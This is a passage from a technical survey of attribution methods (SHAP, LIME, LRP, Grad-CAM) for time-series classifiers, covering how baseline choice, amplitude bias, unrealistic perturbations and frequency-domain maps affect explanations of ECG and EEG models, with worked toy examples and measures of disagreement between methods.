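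Rezaei and Liu solve this without retraining the network. They subtract the minimum from the series, so that "off" is zero again, and store the minimum as an extra value at the end. A small added layer adds the minimum back before the signal enters the network, so the prediction stays the same. They run the attribution method on the shifted series, and the stray relevance in their example disappears. They ignore the extra value's score, because changing that value would shift the whole series.

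A second version replaces each value with its change from the previous one, so that zero means "no change". This suits heartbeats and body movement, where inactivity shows up as a constant level that may not be zero. But the network still receives the running total of the changes. If the method removes a rise of 0.5, every later value drops by 0.5, and the rise's score also includes the effect of that shift on the network's output.

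Other replacement values have drawbacks of their own on an ECG:

| Replacement | What the hidden stretch looks like | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A flat line, often with a jump at each end | A pause in the heartbeat |
| Average of the channel | A flat line at the usual level | A pause, with smaller jumps |
| Random training recordings | Real waves from another patient | Evidence from the other patient's heart |
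| Noise | Rapid, irregular changes | Resemblance to the trembling baseline of atrial fibrillation |

Changing the background set can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a risk score for each beat per minute, and a patient's heart rate is 95. If the background is ordinary ward patients, whose average is 75, the SHAP value for heart rate is +0.4. If it is intensive-care patients, whose average is 100, the value is −0.1. Both values are correct, but each compares the patient with a different group, so a SHAP map is hard to interpret if the study does not describe its background.

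In 2026, Kim and Park measured how the choice of background set changes SHAP maps for recurrent networks. For one test sample from each of four datasets, they computed the maps ten times, changing only the background set. They compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. Kernel SHAP on single values was the most sensitive to the change. TimeSHAP and SequenceSHAP were stable on some datasets and less so on others. WindowSHAP and TSHAP, which score whole time windows, were consistently stable, and Kim and Park's own GroupSegment-SHAP was the most stable.

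The calculations used only the channel averages of the backgrounds, which probably differed little between runs. Kernel SHAP may have reacted strongly because it had far more individual values to score than model evaluations, so a slight change in the averages could produce a quite different map. If so, the result is a reason for caution about small evaluation budgets as much as about backgrounds. It also comes from only one sample per dataset.

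Average test scores change much less with the replacement value. On electricity transformer data, Kim and Park's deletion score fell by 4.0% when they replaced hidden values with zeros instead of averages, and by 4.8% with noise. Papadeas and colleagues also found little difference between zeros and averages for most pairs of dataset and classifier. But an average over many samples can hide large changes in single maps, which are what a cardiologist looks at. It makes sense to compute each important map with two replacement values and trust only what appears in both.

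### Tall waves and quiet segments

Deep SHAP, GradientSHAP and LRP under most rules multiply a factor by the input, or by the difference between the input and a baseline series. Tall waves therefore tend to get high relevance. This matters on an ECG because some diseases show up in low-amplitude parts of the signal.

Gumpfer and colleagues measured the effect in a study from July 2026. They trained four convolutional networks of the same design on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs with 12 leads and a length of ten seconds. Each network detects one condition:

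- Atrioventricular block delays the signal from the upper to the lower heart chambers. Doctors look at the PR interval, from the start of the small first wave to the main spike, where amplitude is low.
- Myocardial ischaemia is a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle. Doctors look at the ST segment, where amplitude is also low.
- Right and left bundle branch block delay the signal within the lower chambers. Doctors look at the shape of the main spike, called the QRS complex, where amplitude is high.

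The networks were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.93 and 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Gumpfer and colleagues used only recordings in which the network had correctly detected the condition. They cut two heartbeats from each recording, stretched each beat to 500 time steps, and kept only positive relevance, which they scaled to a maximum of 1. They then dropped everything below 0.05. Two cardiologists marked the region identified in the guidelines, and the researchers calculated the share of relevance inside it.

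A random map puts 38.1% of its relevance on the ST region, because that region takes up about that share of the heartbeat. To compare conditions, the study therefore rescales each share so that 0% is the random result and 100% means all relevance lies in the region. For ischaemia, a share of 4.6% becomes (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or about −54%. A method's worst-case score is the lowest of its four rescaled scores.

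The 13 methods include LRP with the epsilon rule, LRP with the alpha-beta rule, and LRP with the epsilon rule plus SIGN, which keeps only the sign of the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a replacement series to the recording and multiplies the average by the difference between the two series. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table also includes the raw signal, treated as a relevance map. Correlation is the average rank correlation between absolute amplitude and absolute relevance.

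| Method | Correlation with amplitude | PR interval, atrioventricular block | ST segment, ischaemia | QRS, right block | QRS, left block | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon with SIGN | 0.16 | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 58.9% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 51.0% | 22.9% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 65.5% | 52.2% | 73.1% | 66.3% | 22.8% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 56.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 15.5% |
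| *Random map* | 0.00 | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 54.5% | 36.3% | 40.3% | 50.8% | −2.9% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.33 | 55.5% | 34.7% | 87.0% | 83.5% | −5.5% |
| LRP alpha-beta | 0.43 | 74.1% | 33.8% | 62.2% | 95.5% | −6.9% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% | −8.6% |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 77.4% | 38.6% | 24.3% | 36.0% | −11.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% | −14.6% |
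| *Raw signal* | 1.00 | 12.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 46.5% | −33.1% |
| SmoothGrad × input | 0.65 | 29.0% | 17.4% | 87.5% | 87.6% | −33.4% |
| Deep SHAP | 0.32 | 58.3% | 14.7% | 91.1% | 93.6% | −37.7% |
| LRP-epsilon | 0.67 | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% | −54.0% |

Nine methods scored below the random map for at least one condition, and ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of the 13 methods. LRP-epsilon and Deep SHAP looked excellent on the two bundle branch blocks, where the evidence is in the tallest wave, so a researcher who tested only those conditions would have recommended both.

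The study measures plausibility by comparing the maps with what doctors look for. Gumpfer and colleagues ran no deletion test or randomisation check. They argue that the comparison is still informative because all 13 methods explain the same networks. LRP-epsilon put 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment and the SIGN variant put 63.8%, so they can't both describe the same network well. This doesn't show which one is wrong, because a low share would be accurate if the network recognised ischaemia mainly by the wave after the ST segment.

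Amplitude also can't be the whole explanation. The raw signal puts 35.1% on the ST segment, far more than LRP-epsilon, and Deep SHAP does badly there although its correlation with amplitude is modest. Gradient times input follows amplitude closely but stays above chance for every condition. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient times input does better because it subtracts no replacement series. That doesn't explain LRP's poor result, because LRP's basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input if the network uses only ReLUs. In such a network, the difference between 47.7% for gradient times input and 4.6% for LRP-epsilon would come from ε. Rerunning LRP with a smaller ε would test this.

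The 0.05 cut-off may also favour SIGN. If the main spike is 30 times as tall as the ST segment and the other factor is equal, the segment's scaled relevance is 0.03, so the segment is removed. SIGN gives the spike and the segment the same relevance, so the segment stays.

The ranking held up when the study moved the edges of the marked regions by up to 10 of the 500 steps. When it widened the regions by 20 steps, several amplitude-driven methods rose above chance because the regions then included part of the main spike. LRP-epsilon with SIGN had the best worst-case score every time. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that SIGN is their own method, and they published the code. The study tested one network design and did not include rhythm disorders such as atrial fibrillation. The same regions apply to all 12 leads, so relevance assigned to an uninformative lead still counts as correct if it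 falls at the right time.

The study did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or Kernel SHAP, so it does not rank all four methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP probably share some of the bias, since replacing a tall spike with zeros changes the signal more than replacing a low-amplitude stretch. Grad-CAM multiplies by feature maps rather than the signal itself, but these can also be larger where the signal is taller. A simple check for any method is to plot the raw signal next to the map. If the map highlights the same waves for every condition, amplitude is a likely cause.

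### Hidden segments and impossible signals

LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling change one part of a signal and leave the rest unchanged. Real signals rarely change this way, because neighbouring values depend on each other. At a pulse of 60, flattening half a second of an ECG can remove one beat and leave a gap of two seconds. A network that detects atrial fibrillation may raise its score because of the uneven spacing. LIME then counts the flattened segment as evidence against atrial fibrillation, whatever its waves looked like. Filling the segment with another patient's recording doesn't solve this, since the inserted beat can come too early or too late.

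GradientSHAP also runs the network on unrealistic signals, because it computes gradients at points on a straight line between two recordings. The signal halfway along this line has two sets of heartbeats, each at half height. Deep SHAP runs the network only on the recording and the replacement series, and Grad-CAM and LRP need only the recording. Gumpfer and colleagues left out methods that hide parts of the input because, when the output falls, the cause may be the unrealistic signal rather than the missing evidence.

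Running the model more times reduces the random variation between maps, but the average still depends on how the network treats signals unlike any in its training data. Meng (2024) argues in the thesis *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* that unrealistic copies of the input also make LIME less stable. The network's output can vary sharply among such copies, so the fitted scores depend heavily on which ones LIME randomly generates.

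Meng fills the gaps with values that could have occurred. A generative model learns to produce these values by filling in randomly hidden intervals of real series from the training data. A second network learns to tell the filled series from real ones, which pushes the generative model towards realistic values. SEGAL, Meng's version of LIME, uses realistic neighbours from a generative model instead of copies with hidden segments.

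Realistic filling also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model outputs the value of the second time step and ignores the first, but in real data the two are always equal. Both are 1 in this recording, and the average is 0. The outputs with different steps visible are:

| Visible steps | Hidden steps set to 0 | Hidden steps filled from the data distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
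| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Filling missing time steps with zeros gives the first step a Shapley value of 0 and the second a value of 1, which matches what the model computes. Filling them with realistic values gives each step 0.5, because either step is enough to reconstruct the other, so the first step gets credit even though the model ignores it.

The choice of replacement method therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Replacing values independently shows what the model's calculation uses, but it relies on the model's output for impossible signals. Sampling replacements from the data distribution shows which parts of the signal carry information that the model uses, but it also gives credit to everything correlated with those parts. In a smooth signal, that can be a long stretch around a short event. Independent replacement is the more direct way to find out whether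 a network used a recording artefact, provided that the altered signals are not too unrealistic.

The generative model also takes time to train and run, and it can be wrong. Each kind of data needs its own model, and one trained mostly on healthy hearts may fill gaps with healthy beats. Each partly hidden copy may also need several random fillings. With 500 copies per recording and 20 fillings each, explaining 10,000 ECGs takes 100 million network runs, or about 28 hours at 1,000 runs per second, plus the time to generate the fillings.

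Hertel and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by training their forecaster to work with hidden inputs, but this requires a new network. For an existing network, an easy first step is to plot ten of the altered copies. If a cardiologist would reject them as faulty recordings, the scores need a second check with a different way of filling the gaps.

### When time is the wrong axis

All four methods normally assign scores to points in time, which works well when the evidence is a short event but badly when it is an oscillation that runs through the whole recording. *Time series saliency maps* shows this with a small hand-built network that separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes slow waves and another that passes fast ones. Integrated gradients over time highlights points at regular intervals along the wave, which does not explain the decision.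 The same method over frequencies highlights only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component.

#### An inverse Fourier layer for LRP

Vielhaben and colleagues found a way to compute such a map with LRP for a network that takes an ordinary signal. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, and the inverse transform adds them up again. The method works in four steps:

1. Transform the recording into its frequency components.
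2. Add a layer in front of the network that performs the inverse transform. The network receives the original signal, so its prediction doesn't change.
3. Run LRP as usual to get a relevance R(n) for each time step n.
4. Pass the relevance back through the added layer to the frequency components.

If component k contributes uₖ(n) to the signal at time n, then the signal is x(n) = Σₖ uₖ(n). LRP divides the relevance of each time step in the same proportions:

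Rₖ = Σₙ (uₖ(n) / x(n)) · R(n)

Suppose the signal at one time step is 0.5, made up of 0.2 from the mean, 0.6 from a slow wave and −0.3 from a fast wave. If this step has a relevance of 1, the mean gets 0.4, the slow wave 1.2 and the fast wave −0.6. These still add up to 1, so the frequency map has the same sum as the time map. The software adds only one step to a finished LRP map.

The formula assumes that relevance is the amplitude times some factor, which is true under most LRP rules. The squared-weight rule can give relevance to a value of exactly zero, which the formula cannot assign to any frequency component. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by values near zero.

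To test the method, Vielhaben and colleagues built artificial signals of 2,560 time steps from several sine waves and noise. A small network detected which of four frequencies were present with more than 99% accuracy. The score for each explanation was the relevance on the correct frequencies divided by all positive relevance. LRP scored 0.94 with little noise and 0.80 with strong noise, while the gradient alone scored 0.51 and 0.46. Gradient times input and integrated gradients matched LRP exactly because the network was nearly linear. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the added layer than for LRP in particular.

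A map can also show both time and frequency if the software transforms short windows of the signal, but this made the frequencies less precise. With little noise, the score fell to 0.80 for windows of half the signal, 0.67 for a quarter and 0.36 for a tenth.

On recordings of spoken digits, the frequency map was more concentrated than the time map, with an entropy of 6.00 against 6.69, but it was not clearly more faithful. Deleting the most relevant parts lowered the network's output equally for both maps, and adding them to an empty signal worked slightly better for time steps. Vielhaben and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because deleting a frequency and deleting a time step distort the signal in different ways.

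The frequency map was most useful for finding shortcuts. In one experiment, researchers added noise to the recordings of the digit zero and trained a network on the dataset. The network classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the speaker said. The time map differed from that of a normal network mainly in the silent parts before and after the word. In the frequency map, most of the relevance was below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

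Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. The time map of a normal beat suggested that the network used the main spike. In the frequency map, much of the relevance fell on the component at zero frequency, which is the mean of the signal. This component had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test beats, and the researchers conclude that the network relied on a shortcut.

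That conclusion needs a further check, because the amplitude assumption also applies to frequencies. Each frequency component's relevance is proportional to its size, and the mean (the zero-frequency component) is large in any signal that isn't centred on zero. Subtracting the mean from each beat and running the network again would show more directly whether the predictions depend on the mean.

#### Time maps and frequency maps that disagree

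Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) argue in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* that a time map alone can mislead. They use the uncertainty principle, by which a signal cannot be concentrated in both time and frequency. If a signal of N steps is nonzero at Nₜ steps and its Fourier transform is nonzero at N_f frequencies, then Nₜ · N_f is at least N. With 1,000 steps, a signal confined to 20 of them needs at least 50 frequencies.

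One test computes an attribution map over time and another over frequencies, using an inverse Fourier layer that works with many attribution methods. If the two maps are together more concentrated than the uncertainty principle allows, they can't be the same pattern in two forms. Because maps are rarely exactly zero, the test uses a version of the principle that ignores small values.

Rezaei and colleagues ran the test on five network designs. When the networks classified ECG recordings as adult or newborn, GradientSHAP maps broke the limit in 0% to 4% of samples, depending on the network. When the networks forecast Australian electricity demand, the maps broke it in 38% to 89% of samples. For a forecaster of pedestrian numbers, the time map highlighted the last step and the frequency map highlighted one particular frequency. The researchers conclude that the model uses both the last step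 and that frequency, and that users should see both maps.

The maps can break the limit even if a model uses only one feature of the input. For example, a forecaster that repeats the last value of a series with a steady daily cycle has one bright step in its time map. Its frequency map splits that value into the mean and the daily cycle, so only a few frequencies are bright. Both maps are highly concentrated, although the model never uses the cycle. A broken limit is therefore a good reason to look at both maps, but it does not show that the network learned two separate patterns.

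LIME broke the limit in 64% to 100% of samples in every setting, for a different reason. It caps the number of nonzero scores, which makes every map sparse, whatever parts of the input the network uses. On a signal with an oscillation, a single LIME map marked scattered time steps. Rezaei and colleagues added up 100 runs with different random seeds, and the combined map showed the whole wave. Users who can remove the cap may not need to combine runs.

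#### Choosing another axis

LIME and SHAP can hide Mujkanovic's frequency bands by filtering, which serves a similar purpose to the Fourier layer. Grad-CAM has no equivalent, because adding an inverse Fourier layer in front of the network does not change the last convolutional layer, whose positions still lie along the time axis.

Deletion tests can exaggerate the gain from explaining a model in a better-suited domain, such as frequency instead of time. For a model that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse sensor, *Time series saliency maps* reports that deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute, while deleting the top 3% of time steps changed it by 10.13. A pulse signal consists mostly of a few frequencies, so removing them destroys the heartbeat, whereas removing 3% of the time steps leaves nearly all the beats intact. Part of the difference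 therefore comes from the signal rather than the quality of the maps.

Other axes are useful for different questions. The same paper splits brain recordings into independent sources, which separates a seizure from muscle activity, and splits a forecaster's input into trend and seasonal components. It also warns that a badly chosen axis produces clean-looking but misleading maps. A sparse map is easier to read, but sparseness alone is not evidence that the axis matches what the network uses.

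### Symptoms and remedies

| Assumption | Methods affected | Visible symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement value means "nothing here" | LIME, all versions of SHAP that use a background, and LRP with its fixed zero | Relevance on idle stretches; scores that change sign with another background | Use a value that means inactivity, shift the series so that its minimum is zero, and repeat with a second value |
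| A larger amplitude deserves more relevance | LRP under most rules, Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP; probably LIME and Kernel SHAP | The same tall waves are bright for every class, and the map resembles the raw signal | Compare with the raw signal; for LRP, also compute the SIGN variant and try a smaller ε |
| Parts of the signal can change independently | LIME, Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and GradientSHAP | Altered copies that look like faulty recordings; maps that stay unstable after many runs | Plot the copies; fill gaps with a generative model if the question allows correlated parts to share credit |
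| Time is the right axis | All four in their usual form | Even colour throughout, or bright points at regular intervals | Add an inverse Fourier layer for LRP, hide frequency bands for LIME and SHAP, and show both maps; for Grad-CAM, add a second method |

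## When the four maps agree and when they part

If SHAP and LRP highlight different parts of the same ECG, one of the maps may be wrong, or the two methods may be comparing the recording with different baselines. The maps alone don't show which is the case, but applying both methods to a network small enough to calculate by hand settles the question, because the cause of every score is known.

### A bump that all four methods find

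The signal has one channel and eight time steps. One filter of width 3 slides along the signal without padding, so the filter has six positions, centred on steps 2 to 7. At each position the filter multiplies the three values by its weights, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The output f, which stands in for the class score, is the sum of the six results.

In case A the signal is a bump, x = (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0). All the weights are +1 and there is no bias. The outputs at the six positions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2, so f = 18.

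Each step of the bump lies under three filter positions, so the gradient of f with respect to that step is 3. The basic LRP rule multiplies this gradient by the amplitude, 2, and gives 6. SHAP and LIME hide a step by replacing it with zero. That lowers f by 6 whichever other steps are hidden, so both methods also give 6, provided LIME runs without its penalty.

Grad-CAM has a single feature map here. Its weight is 1, because f rises by 1 for each unit of activation at any position, so the Grad-CAM map is the six activations.

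| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, replacement 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, replacement 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, at the filter centres | – | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |
| SHAP, replacement 2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

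Grad-CAM also highlights the bump, but as a wider peak that extends to steps 3 and 7, where the signal is zero. If the software spreads the six scores evenly over the eight steps, every step except the first gets some colour.

The last row shows how much the agreement depends on using zero as the replacement value. With 2 instead, hiding part of the bump changes nothing, so the bump gets no relevance. The flat steps get negative scores because each keeps f lower than it would be if the whole signal were at 2.

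The three rows are identical because, with positive weights, no bias and no negative inputs, the ReLU never changes its input and the network is a weighted sum. Han and colleagues describe LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods as fits of a linear model to the network, each over a different set of altered inputs. If the network is linear, the choice of altered inputs makes no difference, and the methods can disagree only if they use different replacement values.

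### A gap that only some of them find

In Case B, the signal is x = (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2), the weights are −1 and the bias is +1. A filter position is now active only if the three values under it add up to less than 1, so the filter detects flat stretches, as a real network might detect a pause between heartbeats. Only the position centred on step 5 is active, and f = 1.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
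|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, bounded-input rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, replacement 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, replacement 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, replacement 0 | −0.33 | −0.83 | −1.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.50 |
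| Grad-CAM, stretched to eight steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Basic LRP gives an empty map. The three gap steps under the active position have a value of zero, so they contribute nothing to its total, and the bias absorbs the whole relevance of 1. The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules also divide relevance in proportion to input times weight, so they give the same empty map. The bounded-input rule measures each value's distance from the highest possible value, here 2. All three gap steps are equally far from it, so each gets a third of the relevance.

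SHAP with a replacement value of 2 also gives each gap step one third. Filling any one gap step with 2 switches the active position off, so f is 1 only when all three gap steps are visible, and they share the credit equally. LIME with the same replacement value, equal weights on all copies and no penalty gives each gap step 0.25, because the copies that show the step score 0.25 on average and those that hide it score 0.

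With a replacement value of 0, SHAP instead explains the difference between the actual signal, which scores 1, and a completely flat signal, which scores f = 6 because all six positions are active. The SHAP scores therefore sum to −5. Hiding the gap changes nothing, since it is already zero, so the −5 goes to the pulses on either side. Steps 3 and 7, next to the gap, get the most negative scores. LIME with zeros gives slightly different numbers in the same order, and also gives the gap a score of zero.

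Changing the signal directly shows that the network depends heavily on the gap. Replacing the gap with zeros leaves f at 1, but changing any one gap step to 2 takes f to 0. Yet basic LRP, SHAP with zeros and LIME with zeros all give the gap no relevance. A majority vote among these three and Grad-CAM would find the gap irrelevant, by three to one.

Here, SHAP with a zero baseline correctly explains why the signal scores lower than a flat line, but a zero attribution doesn't mean the network ignored that part of the signal.

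Grad-CAM highlights the gap because the position that detected it is there, and the method uses no replacement value. Its map looks lopsided, even though steps 4, 5 and 6 contribute equally, because the common way of resizing the map stretches six scores evenly over eight steps. Placing the same score at its filter's centre would put 1 on step 5 and 0 on steps 4 and 6.

### Agreement follows the reference

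Case B suggests that the replacement value matters more than whether a method alters the input or passes scores backward through the network, which is how researchers usually sort these methods.

Deep SHAP is a useful test because it passes scores backward, as LRP does, but lets the user choose the replacement series. With a series of 2s it gives each gap step a third, like SHAP with hidden segments. With a series of zeros it gives exactly the eight numbers in the SHAP row for replacement 0. So two very different algorithms match when they share a reference, while one algorithm run with two references produces maps with no highlighted step in common. (The match is exact because the filter's weights are equal and every step that differs from the reference differs by the same amount. In general, Deep SHAP is only an approximation.)

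Basic LRP also uses zero as its reference, but in a slightly different sense. The rule treats a reference signal of zero as producing zero activation in the hidden layer too. This is true in case A because there is no bias. In case B a flat signal switches every position on, so LRP's zero reference no longer matches SHAP's zero signal. Nearly all real networks have biases, so the match between LRP and zero-replacement SHAP in case A is the exception.

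The usual advice to use the average as the replacement value works in case B. The signal's average is 1.25, and any value above 1 switches the active position off, so SHAP gives the gap the same thirds as it does with a replacement value of 2. In case A the average is 0.75, and the bump still gets the highest scores. But an average near the gap's own level would hide the gap again.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no free lunch theorem. For any linear explanation that fits the network well on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear model for all inputs. The more nonlinear the network, the larger that error. In case B, the zero-replacement map comes from copies of the input with hidden steps set to zero. It gives the gap no relevance, so it misses the fall in f from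 1 to 0 when a pulse fills a gap step. The theorem covers LIME and Kernel SHAP directly, but Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT (on which Deep SHAP builds) fall outside its framework.

### How to measure disagreement

The name "disagreement problem" comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Almost all (24) said that the raw scores of different methods can't be compared, which is sensible given that LIME's are slopes and SHAP's are shares of an output. They compared the most important features, the order of those features and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

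| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both maps have in common |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both maps place at the same rank |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k in common that also have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same rank and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features |
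| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the chosen set that both maps put in the same order |

A feature of a signal can be a time step, a segment or a channel. The first four measures pick the top k features by absolute value.

How a ranking treats negative scores can reverse the result. Case B has two SHAP maps, with replacement values 2 and 0. If the ranking keeps the signs, the gap comes first in both maps, because zero is higher than the negative scores around it, and Spearman's correlation is +0.87. If the ranking uses absolute values, the gap comes first in one map and last in the other, and the correlation is −0.87. The overlap of the top three steps is 100% with signs and 0% without. A study that reports a correlation of 0.87 between two maps therefore has to state how it treated negative scores, especially since LRP and Grad-CAM in case A, which do highlight the same bump,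 also correlate at only 0.88.

Overlap scores also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of k features out of n share, on average, a fraction k/n of their features. With 20 segments and a top five, that is 25%. One dataset used by Krishna and colleagues, for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, has only seven features, and k is 5. Two random maps then have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and it can't fall below 0.6, so scores that look high on such a dataset may mean very little.

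Rank correlation has a different weakness on long signals. Most of the 12,000 values in an ECG map are close to zero and their order is largely noise, but each one counts as much as a peak. Two maps that highlight the same heartbeat can therefore have a low correlation. Overlap of the top segments is a sensible measure for timing, and rank correlation is a sensible measure for short lists, such as the 12 leads.

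### What studies have found

On images, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when both scored the same regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. They concluded that the size of the scored units may strongly affect agreement. But the two comparisons also involve different methods, and integrated gradients, unlike SmoothGrad, multiplies by the input.

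The results on tabular data point to that second difference. Gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Only the methods in the first pair multiply by the input.

The experiment closest to a time series used an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. The methods disagreed more than they did on tabular data, and Krishna and colleagues link this to the larger number of features. If so, the methods should disagree even more on long signals scored step by step.

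#### Brain recordings

Two 2026 studies compare methods on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Both use the recordings to predict whether a patient has depression, and both rank the 19 electrodes by importance.

Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, ran six methods, including GradientSHAP and integrated gradients, on large pretrained networks. These networks included the transformer CBraMod and EEGMamba, which processes the signal as a running state. They averaged the scores over recordings that the network had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, then ranked the electrodes. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the other five.

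| Network and class | Kernel SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, healthy | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| CBraMod, depression | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| EEGMamba, healthy | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.27 |
| EEGMamba, depression | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.22 |

The figures for SHAP and LIME are averages that include Grad-CAM, which lowers them. For CBraMod, the average correlation among the other five methods is about 0.97 for healthy people and 0.92 for people with depression. On a separate collection of normal and abnormal EEGs, those five methods picked the same top five channels for abnormal recordings, while Grad-CAM picked different ones.

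Ma and Wang attribute this to Grad-CAM's design, which assumes that feature maps are laid out like the input, whereas transformers cut the signal into patches. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the same method on the same transformer gave 0.73 for one class and −0.36 for the other.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* found the opposite pattern in a convolutional network trained on EEG data from 140 people. Grad-CAM agreed with nearly all the other methods, and Deep SHAP was the outlier. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.93 between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, but only 0.36 to 0.44 between Deep SHAP and the other methods.

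The 0.93 agreement is less impressive than it looks because it presumably compares two closely related methods. The study scored electrodes with gradient times input alongside Grad-CAM, and the electrode ranking reported under Grad-CAM's name presumably comes from gradient times input. Integrated gradients is the averaged version of that same calculation, so Grad-CAM itself may not have contributed to the agreement.

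The study attributes Deep SHAP's low agreement to its basis in Shapley values, but its replacement values are an equally plausible cause. Deep SHAP compared each recording with 40 random training segments, while the occlusion method, which hides short stretches of one electrode at a time, filled them with zeros. However, a method that shuffled each electrode's signal between recordings also used real signals as replacements, and it agreed closely with integrated gradients (0.89). The recordings may also differ, since the study describes those for integrated gradients as correctly detected cases and those for Deep SHAP only as test samples. With this many differences, the cause of the low agreement is unclear.

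#### Which channel, and when

Both studies measured agreement about electrodes after averaging over many recordings. Agreement about timing seems much lower. The depression study also tried to compare maps over time, but the maps were too unstable to show any consistent pattern.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on one randomly chosen arousal, a brief disruption of sleep. Their network finds arousals in overnight recordings of breathing, muscle tension, brain activity and other signals. Both methods used the same random noise as the replacement series.

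The two methods agreed very well about which channels mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Within most channels, their scores over time correlated only weakly, and only the abdominal breathing belt showed a moderate correlation. The pulse channel ranked second in DeepLIFT's summary of the whole dataset but had the lowest agreement over time.

Kraft and colleagues read the result as support for using DeepLIFT, which they then showed to eight sleep specialists. The channel ranking does support that, as far as one event can. The weak agreement over time matters more to a specialist who wants to know which second of the recording triggered the alarm. Kraft and colleagues also found that Pearson correlation and cosine similarity ranked the channels in much the same order, while Spearman's correlation differed because it penalises small shifts in a peak. The study did not run Grad-CAM, LIME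 or LRP. Its two methods are closely related, and less similar methods could well agree less.

#### One method compared with itself

How well a method agrees with itself is a useful baseline. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same stretch of signal at the start, middle or end of a longer, noise-filled frame. They trained networks on all three versions and checked whether the saliency map of the stretch stayed the same.

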